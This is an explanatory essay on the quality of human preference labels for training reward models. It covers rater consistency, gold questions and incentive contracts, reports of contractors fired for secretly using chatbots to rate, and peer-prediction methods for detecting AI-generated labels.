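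The paper's figures for the effect of removing less consistent raters also require careful reading. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The paper also reports that removing these raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, using a score of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The total is 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the 18.6% figure. If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

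Some verdicts would also flip if Li and colleagues kept a random half of the raters, particularly in this dataset, because they selected mostly borderline prompts, with 64% at the middle three of eleven harm levels. They did not compare their result with random halves.

Even if inconsistent raters really are more lenient, that would not settle whether to remove them. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, although personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Leniency may be a considered view, and a developer who filters it out would be choosing a stricter standard while appearing only to clean the data.

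### Objections and replies

The simplest objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that raters were not paying attention. If so, clearer tasks and removing careless raters would solve most of the problem. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that wording and content affect how often inconsistencies occur. But they give no separate figures for the people who passed, and inattention remains a plausible explanation for several of the PRISM examples.

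Another objection is that statistical models can already handle unreliable raters, for instance by adding a parameter for each person to the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers answer that someone with no opinion and someone swayed by wording need different treatment, and that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean one way. This seems right for wording effects that most raters share, but less convincing for leniency, because a parameter for each rater's strictness could correct for a constant bias. Having raters choose between two answers removes that bias without extra modelling.

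The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. They recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. They also consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough for a reliable estimate. That is optimistic, because 20 repeats give a standard error of nine points for a rater whose true self-agreement is 80%. This is precise enough to catch most people who click at random, but not to rank the other raters. In the researchers' example, each rater labels 2,000 items, so repeating 5% gives 100 repeats and a standard error of four points.

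The researchers acknowledge they have not tested whether filtering out or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model. OpenAI's summarisation team had seen no improvement from leaving out raters who agreed less with the team's researchers, but disagreeing with researchers is a different fault from scoring the same answer inconsistently.

### Hidden repeats as a test for drift

Repeats can also show whether a rater's standard is moving in one direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of annoying antithesis in research papers, two raters each labelled 1,000 passages in two batches. In each batch, 40 passages from early in a rater's order reappeared later under new identifiers, which gave 80 hidden repeats per rater. One rater kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67.

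These figures help explain why the two raters agreed on only 74% of passages when choosing between "annoying", "legitimate" and "unsure". Their average self-agreement was 80%, so by the formula above, wavering accounted for about 20 of the 26 points of disagreement, much of it between "legitimate" and "unsure". On the simpler question of whether a passage was annoying, wavering accounted for about half of the disagreement. The researchers attribute the disagreement more to differences between the raters than to wavering, but these numbers support that explanation only weakly.

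The researchers tested for drift with the McNemar test, which considers only the labels that changed and compares the number of changes in each direction. Without drift, each change is equally likely to go either way. The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, an almost even split (p = 1). The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, but without drift, two changes would still go in the same direction half the time (p = 0.5).

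Neither result is strong evidence that the raters' standards were stable. With only two changes, p cannot be lower than 0.5. It takes at least six changes, all in the same direction, to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The repeats also couldn't show whether the second rater's standard changed between batches. That rater's rate of "annoying" labels nearly doubled from the first batch to the second, a jump of about two standard errors, but each repeat came in the same batch as the original, so no passage was labelled both before and after the jump. The first rater's rate was the same in both batches but rose from 11.5% to 17.9% in a later session, which also used new passages. Carrying some passages over from each batch to the next would have tested both changes directly.

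For preference labels, the organiser has to decide which direction to test, because "first answer" and "second answer" mean nothing by themselves. The organiser could compare the number of changes from the shorter answer to the longer one with the number of changes the other way. Suppose that a fifth of repeated labels change and that 70% of those changes favour the longer answer. The share of repeated pairs on which raters choose the longer answer then rises by 8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this shift, the organiser needs about 47 changed labels, or 235 repeats. Three raters with 100 repeats each would be enough if they are all drifting the same way, which is a kind of drift that agreement between raters could miss.

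High self-agreement can be a reason for suspicion when the task calls for interpretation. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert reader with three families of language models on three Sumerian myths. Each divided the myths into segments and gave every segment one of seven labels. When repeating the task months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Shvets proposes that when supposedly human labels are as stable as the divisions, a model may have produced them. The evidence comes from a single reader, but it suggests that a rater who passes the work to a chatbot might score better on self-agreement than one who reads every answer.

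## Questions with known answers, and pay that depends on them

Raters can be consistent but wrong, so organisers also test them on items with known correct labels. They mix these gold questions in with the ordinary items and try to keep raters from recognising them. The scores can determine how much each rater earns or whether they stay on the project. In 2019, Scale AI removed raters from OpenAI's project based on such scores.

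### What twenty gold questions reveal

Suppose a rater answers 20 gold questions and needs 16 right to pass. If the rater has the same probability p of being right on each, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ (k = 16 to 20) C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which k answers are right. The chance of passing is 96% for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 63% for one who is right 80% of the time, and 24% for one who is right 70% of the time.

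Repeating the test fails more weak raters but also more good ones. If failing meant dismissal, two tests would remove 94% of the raters who are right 70% of the time. But over 14 weekly batches, the number Meta collected for Llama 2, a rater who is right 90% of the time would have a 46% chance of failing at least once. If failing only meant losing a bonus, that rater would lose one about every 23 weeks, a much less serious mistake than dismissal.

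The organiser also finds out late how accurate a rater is. If one item in 20 is a gold question, a rater has labelled 400 items by the time the organiser can score 20 gold answers.

### Care that the organiser cannot see

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) study how such tests could motivate raters as well as sort them. The two papers share some authors, and both use the principal-agent model from economics, in which one party pays another for work but cannot observe how carefully the other does it.

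First, the company announces how pay will depend on a test. The rater then chooses η, the share of items to judge carefully, and picks at random on the rest. Finally, the company checks n items and pays according to the result. Judging carefully takes effort, and each equal increase in η takes at least as much extra effort as the one before. The rater also dislikes risk, and would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150.

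If the company could see η, it could pay a fixed wage for an agreed level of care. Because it sees only the results of n checks, pay depends partly on luck, and a rater who dislikes risk wants extra money to accept that. The company therefore does worse than it would with perfect information. The papers calculate how quickly this loss shrinks as n grows.

### Checking against an expert or against the rater

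Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two kinds of check. An expert can label n of the rater's items, or the rater can unknowingly label n items twice, as in the hidden repeats of the previous section. In both cases the model gives:

P(labels match) = (1 + c × η) / 2

The number c measures how strongly a rater's care affects the rate of matches. For repeats, c = 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater changes a label. For expert checks, c is the average over all pairs of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer and p_e is the probability that the expert does. When a pair is close, both probabilities are near one half, so even a careful rater matches the expert only about half the time.

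This makes expert checks expensive. On three public preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater to keep errors reasonably low. That test uses the true preference probability for every pair, which no real expert knows. On a fourth dataset, where one answer is usually clearly better, far fewer checks are enough. The researchers point out that if raters label 1,000 pairs a week, a company that can afford several hundred expert checks per rater might as well hire the experts to do the labelling.

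They recommend repeats instead, but the advantage depends heavily on δ. They set δ to 0.02 in their main simulation of pay, so a careful rater repeats 99% of labels. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices, and if they were careful throughout, δ was 0.64. The table applies the formula to both values, and to expert checks at the 63% agreement Anthropic reported, assuming its workers were careful throughout. The last column gives the number of checks needed for an 80% chance of catching a rater who is careful on 80% of items, while wrongly flagging at most about 5% of fully careful raters.

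| Kind of check | c | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful on 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 63% agreement | 0.26 | 63% | 60% | about 2,150 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 99% | 89% | about 30 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.64 | 0.36 | 68% | 64% | about 1,050 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that repeats are advantageous for a broader range of δ. That is also true here, but a twofold saving is much less attractive than a seventyfold one.

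The formula for repeats also ignores the possibility that a rater is careful with an item the first time and careless the second. Suppose a rater has an independent 80% chance of being careful each time they see an item, and always gives the same label when careful. Both labels will be careful for only 64% of items, so the rater will give the same label on 82% of repeats, not the 90% the formula predicts. A company using the formula would conclude that the rater was careful on only 64% of items.

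More seriously, the model accounts for only those bad raters who pick at random. A rater who always chooses the longer answer will match every repeat and finish quickly. If the bonus depends on self-agreement, raters have a reason to adopt this habit, and the errors it produces are systematic.

### A bonus or a sliding scale

The papers compare two simple contracts. A binary contract pays a base wage plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes the test, for instance by matching on at least k of n checks. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks that the rater passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's loss shrinks at these rates:

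binary contract: loss ∝ 1 / √(I × n × log n)

linear contract: loss ∝ 1 / (I × n)

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about the rater's care. For both kinds of check, it equals c² / (1 − c²η²) at the level of care the company would choose if it could observe the rater's care. The researchers also prove that no contract can beat the linear rate. Going from 20 checks to 100 divides the loss by 5 under a linear contract and by about 2.8 under a binary one. The theorems do not give the size of the loss, so they do not show which contract has the smaller loss at 20 checks.

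In the later paper, Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the slower rate for bonuses applies to a wider family of tests. The slowness is surprising because ordinary statistical tests become reliable exponentially fast as the sample grows. The rates differ because a rater can respond to the test, unlike the fixed quantity that an ordinary test measures.

With the 80% pass mark from the earlier example and 20 gold questions, a rater whose accuracy slips from 90% to 85% is 13 percentage points less likely to pass. With 100 questions the difference is 7 points, and with 500 it is almost zero. A longer test with the same pass mark therefore gives good raters less reason to maintain their accuracy. To prevent this, the company has to raise the pass mark closer to the accuracy it wants, but then some good raters will fail by chance.

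The result depends on raters being able to adjust their care by small amounts. Liu, Wang and colleagues contrast it with Frick, Iijima and Ishii's earlier finding that the loss under a bonus shrinks exponentially if people can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. Small adjustments seem more realistic for someone deciding how closely to read.

A linear contract avoids a sudden drop in pay at the pass mark, but Liu, Cai and colleagues note that it gives the company less clear control over how much care the rater takes. Pay must also vary more with the score when checks are noisy. For a rater who does not mind risk, the pay at stake must be proportional to 1/c. With expert checks at c = 0.26, pay would have to vary almost four times as much with the score as it would with repeats at c = 0.98. Raters who live on this income may find that hard to accept.

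Neither paper tests whether raters become more careful when pay depends on a score. The closest evidence comes from Hata and colleagues' work on image labelling, where a stricter required score drove people away without raising accuracy. Pay that depends on a test may therefore improve the labels mainly by changing who stays.

### Choosing questions with certain answers

Liu, Cai and colleagues draw two requirements for gold questions from their model. The right answer must be certain, because if careful people disagree about it, a wrong answer is poor evidence of carelessness. Their example of a bad gold question is a choice between two long accounts of the history of the bed, neither obviously better. Gold questions must also resemble the ordinary items, because a rater who can spot the gold questions can answer only those carefully.

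The researchers suggest using a few tens of gold questions, or up to about a hundred, and finding them with an existing reward model. The organiser takes the pairs with the largest score gaps, where the model's predictions are most confident, and experts can then remove unsuitable ones. The researchers tested an open reward model from Skywork on six public datasets. In most of them, its predictions matched over 90% of the recorded labels for the most confident tenth of pairs. The researchers describe all six as human preference datasets, although GPT-4 rated the responses in one of them, UltraFeedback.

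The two requirements are hard to meet together because the most certain pairs are usually the most lopsided, and lopsided pairs stand out when most of the work consists of close ones. The reward model's high confidence may also come from a bias. OpenAI's summarisation reward model gave length more weight than raters did, and a company that chose gold questions with such a model could end up paying raters to reproduce its bias. Expert review reduces this danger only if the experts judge the pairs without seeing the model's choice.

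To test their method, Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person read nine pairs of answers to risky requests and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary pairs for which the reward model's prediction had high confidence. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a note telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

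The researchers then compared accuracy on the seven other pairs between people who passed the gold questions and people who did not. With real gold questions, those who passed were right 92.2% of the time and those who failed 81.1%, a gap of 11 points. With the notes, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. The researchers conclude from this difference that real gold questions are better at identifying good raters.

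The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. With seven answers per person and 45 people in each half, the 4-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of roughly 5 points at best. On a pair about making a former partner feel bad, the note told people to select the answer with the harmful advice. Anyone who missed the note but judged the pair correctly would therefore fail the check, which would make the failing group look better and narrow the gap.

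Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so the results also do not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Finding out would require a third group that received the same total pay but took no test.

### Gold questions over many rounds

Gold questions become less useful as raters learn to recognise them. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that workers can exploit the limited size of the gold set by pooling what they see. This is fairly easy with preference data, because often only one rater labels each ordinary pair, so any pair that two raters have both seen is probably a gold question. If ten raters each see a random 20 out of 100 gold questions, they can identify about 62 of them by looking for pairs that at least two raters have seen.

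If a rater who is right 70% of the time recognises ten of the 20 gold questions and answers those ten correctly, the chance of passing rises from 24% to 85%. An organiser can make gold questions harder to identify by sending many ordinary pairs to several raters, as OpenAI's summarisation team did with its shared pool, and by retiring gold questions after a few uses.

Some organisers use visible tests, which show raters the gold answers as feedback. In experiments on marking objects in images, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that visible tests both before and during the work kept quality higher than either alone, and that warnings and bonuses helped further. But visible tests use up gold questions quickly, and the result may not hold for preferences, where the answers are less certain.

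Easy gold questions also fail to detect poor judgment on hard pairs. A rater who is right on 95% of clear pairs and guesses on close ones will pass a 20-question test of clear pairs 99.7% of the time. If 60% of ordinary pairs are close, more than half of that rater's labels are guesses. The problem grows as the policy improves and more pairs become close. A rater who gives the work to a chatbot, a practice covered in the next section, may also do well on questions that are easy for a reward model.

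Harder gold questions carry the opposite risk of penalizing raters for their taste. Suppose the "right" answer to 5 of the 20 questions is the longer one, but careful people disagree about those 5. A rater who prefers the shorter answer on all 5 can get at most 15 right, and so will fail however carefully they read. After a few rounds, most of the remaining raters will prefer longer answers. They will agree with each other more often, and the reward model will learn a preference for length that the selection of raters has exaggerated.

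Finally, old gold questions gradually stop resembling the current policy's answers, as happened in OpenAI's 2019 project. Liu, Cai and colleagues' method avoids this by choosing gold questions from the pairs waiting for labels, so each batch can supply its own. But scores from different rounds are then not comparable. Repeating some gold questions from each round in the next would help, as repeating a fixed set of ordinary pairs does, but would also give raters more time to recognise them.

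### Inferring care from comparisons between models

Gold questions and repeats both require control over what raters see. Companies also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers, for example in ChatGPT, and there the users write the prompts themselves. For this case, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing answers from two models, one stronger than the other, and keeping track of how often each user picks the stronger one:

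P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is again the user's level of care, from 0 for random choices to 1 for full attention. An algorithm alternates between estimating how care varies across all users and estimating each user's level. The company then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive, whom it can identify without reading any prompts.

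The method requires a value for μ, the probability that an attentive user picks the stronger model, because μ can't be estimated from the users' choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or attentive to only a fifth of the pairs and guessing on the rest if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ.

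They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. The users chose based on a reward model's scores when they were attentive and at random when they were careless. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by direct preference optimisation, first on all the labels and then only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the model it started from. The last column shows the results when the filter used each simulated user's true level of care.

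| Source of the two answers | μ | All labels | Filtered | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering did not help when the same model wrote both answers, as the formula predicts. Two successive versions of a policy may be almost as similar. With μ at 0.55, a user with η of 0.98 would pick the stronger model about 27 times out of 50, and a user with η of 0.2 about 26 times. Telling these users apart would take about 1,000 labels from each. A developer could increase the difference by showing users answers from a much weaker model, but Cai and Li note that answers that are too poor can make training worse.

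The simulation also could not show how the method treats users with minority tastes, because every attentive user had the same taste. Real users would look careless if they preferred the weaker model's shorter answers, or if their questions were so simple that both models answered them well. But someone who always clicks the longer answer would look highly attentive if the stronger model writes more. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts, which would help with simple questions but not with differences of taste.

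### Pay by the hour and by the task

Even without a bonus, most raters' pay gives them a reason to hurry or to linger. Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found most of the raters for its 2022 dataset, pays by the task. If a careful comparison takes five minutes and pays $1.25, the rater earns $15 an hour. Spending three more minutes to check a fact lowers the hourly rate for that comparison to about $9.40. Paying by the task may partly explain why Anthropic's workers often let broken links through.

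A bonus has to outweigh what a rater gains by skimming. For example, a rater might skim to cut the time per comparison from five minutes to three, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%. On a batch of 400 comparisons that pays $500, skimming would save 13 hours, worth $200 at the same hourly rate. It would also lower the chance of passing the 20-question test from 96% to 24%. To make care worthwhile, the bonus would have to be at least $200/0.72, or about $280, which is more than half the base pay. Smaller bonuses would mostly reward raters who would have been careful anyway.

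Hourly pay removes the reward for skimming but rewards working slowly, so companies often set time limits. These limits can again pressure workers to hurry. Workers describe this in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey that the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) produced with the advocacy group TechEquity. A worker at the contractor Telus said that someone who spent ten minutes on a task estimated at five would be paid for only five. A former worker for the platform Outlier described tasks that expired at a maximum time and then paid nothing, regardless of how much work the person had done.

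The survey covered 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, 15 of whom also gave longer interviews. The union and TechEquity recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints, and the jobs ranged from rating search results to writing content. The percentages therefore do not describe preference raters in general, but the workers' accounts show how seemingly reasonable rules can work in practice.

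Of the respondents, 69% had to meet average estimated times, and more than half of these felt the times were often too short for accurate work. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker never learned why finished tasks were rejected. Unclear standards undermine a central assumption of the principal-agent model, that raters know how the company will judge them before they decide how careful to be. If raters have to guess the standard, a bonus cannot direct their care toward meeting it.

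Testing raters without training them adequately causes similar problems. Telus workers took quality-control tasks every week, but one said that training covered only simple cases. A worker at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, said that raters were expected to be 97% accurate but that their instructions did not cover the range of answers they had to rate. One wrong answer on a 20-question test would miss that target, so a rater who is right 95% of the time would fail 64% of the time.

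Time limits may also change which items get labels. More than 60% of workers said they skipped tasks at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If preference raters do the same, long answers and answers that need checking will more often go to people willing to judge them quickly. Short, easy gold questions will not reveal the problem, because few people will need to skip them.

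## OpenAI contractors dismissed for using AI to do the rating

Instead of skimming, a rater who wants to finish sooner can have a chatbot read both answers and pick one within seconds. A preference label that a language model produces is called an AI label. Developers sometimes collect AI labels openly, as the next section describes, but some raters pass them off as their own judgment. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors working to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI.

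### Documents and anonymous accounts

The site's reporter, Joseph Cox, relied on leaked internal documents and on workers who spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor summarises what the user wanted in each conversation, then critiques several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven. Eight days after his first article, Cox reported the dismissals in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). The dismissals may have come from this project or from others.

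The documents are good evidence of the rules. According to one of them, OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Some contractors review the work of others, and their instructions forbid them to use AI for any part of the job, including Grammarly and AI translation. They are also forbidden to use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Reviewers are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and not to tell suspected workers what raised the suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

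The evidence for the dismissals comes mainly from the workers. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, and two said that people had been fired or removed for using AI. One said it happened all the time, and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another described chat channels where reviewers post examples and ask whether they are AI. The answer is usually yes, but people post examples they already suspect, so the answers are weak evidence of how common AI use is.

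Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The spokesperson gave no numbers. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply about the dismissals in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, and its answers about Project Lily concerned users' privacy.

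The rate of AI use on these projects is therefore unknown. Even a full count of dismissals would not be enough to determine it, because the count would leave out anyone who was not caught. It is also unclear whether the dismissed contractors used AI to choose their ratings, to write their comments or both.

Low pay is unlikely to be the only reason contractors used AI to do the rating. Project Lily reportedly pays over $50 an hour, but a reviewer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* called the work "very rote" and said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox they felt no joy in the work.

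### Similar accounts from other projects

*Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Mercor spokeswoman who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the outputs of AI models. Mercor also requires contractors to install time-tracking software.

HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in AI) summarises *New Scientist*'s mid-2026 interviews with AI trainers, who were given pseudonyms. "Alice" said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI and tried to catch people who did, but she didn't think they could stop it, because a worker only has to tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that involved catching others. His employer's software took random screenshots,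 and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab or folders whose names gave the worker away. "Carol" started by asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that it became easier to put everything through one.

A simple ban fits Carol's case poorly because she was at first trying to follow the instructions more closely, which is roughly what a company wants from a rater.

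Older reports concern Scale AI, the company that supplied OpenAI's raters in 2019. Futurism cites internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained about Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Workers who were supposed to be experts submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish and explanations written by GPT, and were often still paid. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes Scale's publicly accessible spreadsheets, which marked workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating".

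### How many crowdworkers use language models

*Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes a 2023 experiment in which a group at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts. The group estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. With only 44 workers, sampling error alone is about 15 percentage points in either direction.

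In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) repeated the task four to six weeks later with 161 people on Prolific. They trained a classifier on human summaries from before language models were widespread and on summaries by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Three methods of estimating overall language model use from the classifier's output gave figures between 33 and 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text but only 9% of the others, which is reassuring because it had no information about copying.

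The researchers then tested ways to prevent this on 720 people. Without restrictions, estimated use was 27.6%. When they asked people directly not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy, the estimate fell to 15.9%. The size of the drop is uncertain because each condition had only about 80 people, but the direct request and both obstacles the researchers tried had significant effects overall. Asking people only to use their own words made little difference.

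Asking workers afterwards was not a reliable check. Strict criteria, such as an impossibly short completion time or stray text pasted from the ChatGPT website, identified 31 people, and only 11 of them admitted using AI. Prevention can also make detection harder, since a researcher who disables copying and pasting can no longer use it as a clue.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors, and 13 had taken no action against the workers. Nine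 survey respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The survey's 44% is a share of researchers rather than workers, and researchers who have had trouble with AI may be more likely to respond. None of these figures measures AI use in preference labelling. Veselovsky and colleagues expected AI use to spread to multiple-choice tasks, if it had not already, because workers have the same financial reasons to use it there.

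### A choice between A and B leaves no text to inspect

Cox's sources mentioned repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work as signs of AI use. Only speed applies to a preference label with no written explanation, and a rater can hide it by waiting before clicking. The label has two possible values, and an honest rater could have chosen either, so no detector could detect AI use from the label alone.

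Project Lily asks raters for written comments, which give a reviewer text to examine. But a rater can take the rating from a chatbot and write the comment unaided, and the comment will then look human-written. Screenshots show a chatbot used on the same computer, but not one used on a phone.

Even with text, a single clue is weak evidence. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that a clue appears in the work of 60% of them and 10% of the others. A reviewer who relied on it would suspect 600 AI users and 900 innocent people. If the reviewer required three such clues, and the clues were independent, the suspects would be 216 AI users and nine innocent people. This supports the instruction to judge the overall pattern, although the reviewer would miss almost four fifths of the AI users. The clues may not be independent, since someone who has learned formal written English may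 show several of them without using AI. Workers who never hear why they are under suspicion have little chance to explain.

Ordinary quality checks may favour people who use AI. A chatbot can pass gold questions, and two raters who consult the same chatbot will agree. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries the classifier flagged kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others. The flagged summaries were also much more alike, which matters most when the purpose is to record how people's preferences differ.

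Cox mentions the danger of model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get steadily worse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that this was a worst case and probably not happening, because even 10% human data prevents it. For preference labels, the more immediate danger is systematic error. Both answers in a pair usually come from a model, so the human contributes the choice between them. Suppose a fifth of labels come from a chatbot that picks the longer answer 80% of the time on pairs where people would split evenly. The longer answer then gets 56% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score it 0.24 higher. Contractors on Project Lily are supposed to discourage flattery, emojis and "AI-speak", and a chatbot with the same habits would be a poor judge of them.

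### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Cox does not say that this person worked for OpenAI. The contractor doubted that these choices made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The doubt is probably justified for one person. If 90% of careful labels for a pair favour answer A, the correct score gap is 2.20. If one rater in 300 always chose the worse answer, the gap would fall only to 2.17. If 10% of raters did so, A's share would drop to 82% and the gap to 1.52. If those 10% chose at random instead, A's share would be 86% and the gap 1.82. Deliberate reversal therefore lowers A's share by twice as many percentage points as carelessness does.

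It is also easier to detect. A rater who chose at random would pass the 20-question test from the previous section only 0.6% of the time, and one who preferred the worse answer would pass even less often. A saboteur who judged easy pairs honestly and reversed only the close ones would be much harder to find, because careful raters also disagree on close pairs.

### Scoring raters by what an AI's labels do not explain

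Peer prediction scores each person's answers based on how well they predict other people's, so it doesn't require knowing which answers are right. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to find raters who submit AI-generated labels.

They started from an existing rule called correlated agreement. It compares two raters on a pair of answers that both have labelled, q, and then compares the first rater's label on q with the second rater's label on a different pair, q′:

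score = T(first rater on q, second rater on q) − T(first rater on q, second rater on q′)

With two options, T is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they differ. With a longer scale, T is 1 for any combination of labels that occurs on the same pair more often than by chance. Subtracting the second term removes the reward for habits. Someone who always clicks the first answer matches other raters as often on different pairs as on the same pair, so they score zero on average.

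But raters who use the same chatbot would score highly under this rule, because their labels match on the same pair for a reason that has nothing to do with reading it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues therefore have the organiser label the pairs with a chatbot too. The organiser sorts the pairs into groups by the chatbot's label, k, and always draws q and q′ from the same group. For two options, the expected score is:

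Σ_k P(k) × [P(match on the same pair | k) − P(match on different pairs | k)]

Suppose the organiser's chatbot chooses A on 100 pairs. Two careful raters both choose A on 60 of them, both choose B on 20, and split on the other 20, so they match on 80%. Each chooses A 70% of the time, so if we compared their choices on different pairs, they would match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. If someone who copies the same chatbot replaces one of them, that person always chooses A and matches the remaining careful rater on 70% of pairs. They would also match 70% of the time on different pairs, so their score is zero. The table assumes that the chatbot chooses B on another 100 pairs, where the raters' choices follow the same pattern with A and B swapped.

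| Two raters compared | Raw agreement | Score without AI labels | Score with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and careful | 80% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Careful and AI user | 70% | 0.20 | 0 |
| AI user and AI user | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Careful and random | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Two raters who both use AI get the highest score if the scoring leaves out the organiser's AI labels. Including the labels means that only careful raters score above zero, because only they have information in common about where the chatbot differs from people. A saboteur who always reversed a careful judgment would score −0.22.

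### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The method cannot work if the organiser's labels explain too little of what AI users have in common. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two guarantees with different requirements.

The stronger guarantee covers any way of cheating, up to a small error. It requires that a rater's AI label add almost no information about the right answer once the organiser's AI label is known. It also requires that two raters' AI labels be almost independent of each other once the right answer and the organiser's label are known.

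The weaker guarantee covers "naive strategies", in which a rater judges some pairs carefully and copies an AI or guesses on the rest. It requires only that, after allowing for the organiser's labels, two careful raters share more information than two AI users do, and more than an AI user and a careful rater do. Both guarantees also assume that the pairs are interchangeable draws from one source and that the raters are alike, which is only roughly true for preference labels.

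The researchers checked these requirements on three kinds of label for offensive comments and on 10,461 preference pairs, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They used five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The requirements for the stronger guarantee failed, because two answers from the same model stayed related even after allowing for a third answer. The weaker requirement mostly held when the organiser used the same model as the cheaters.

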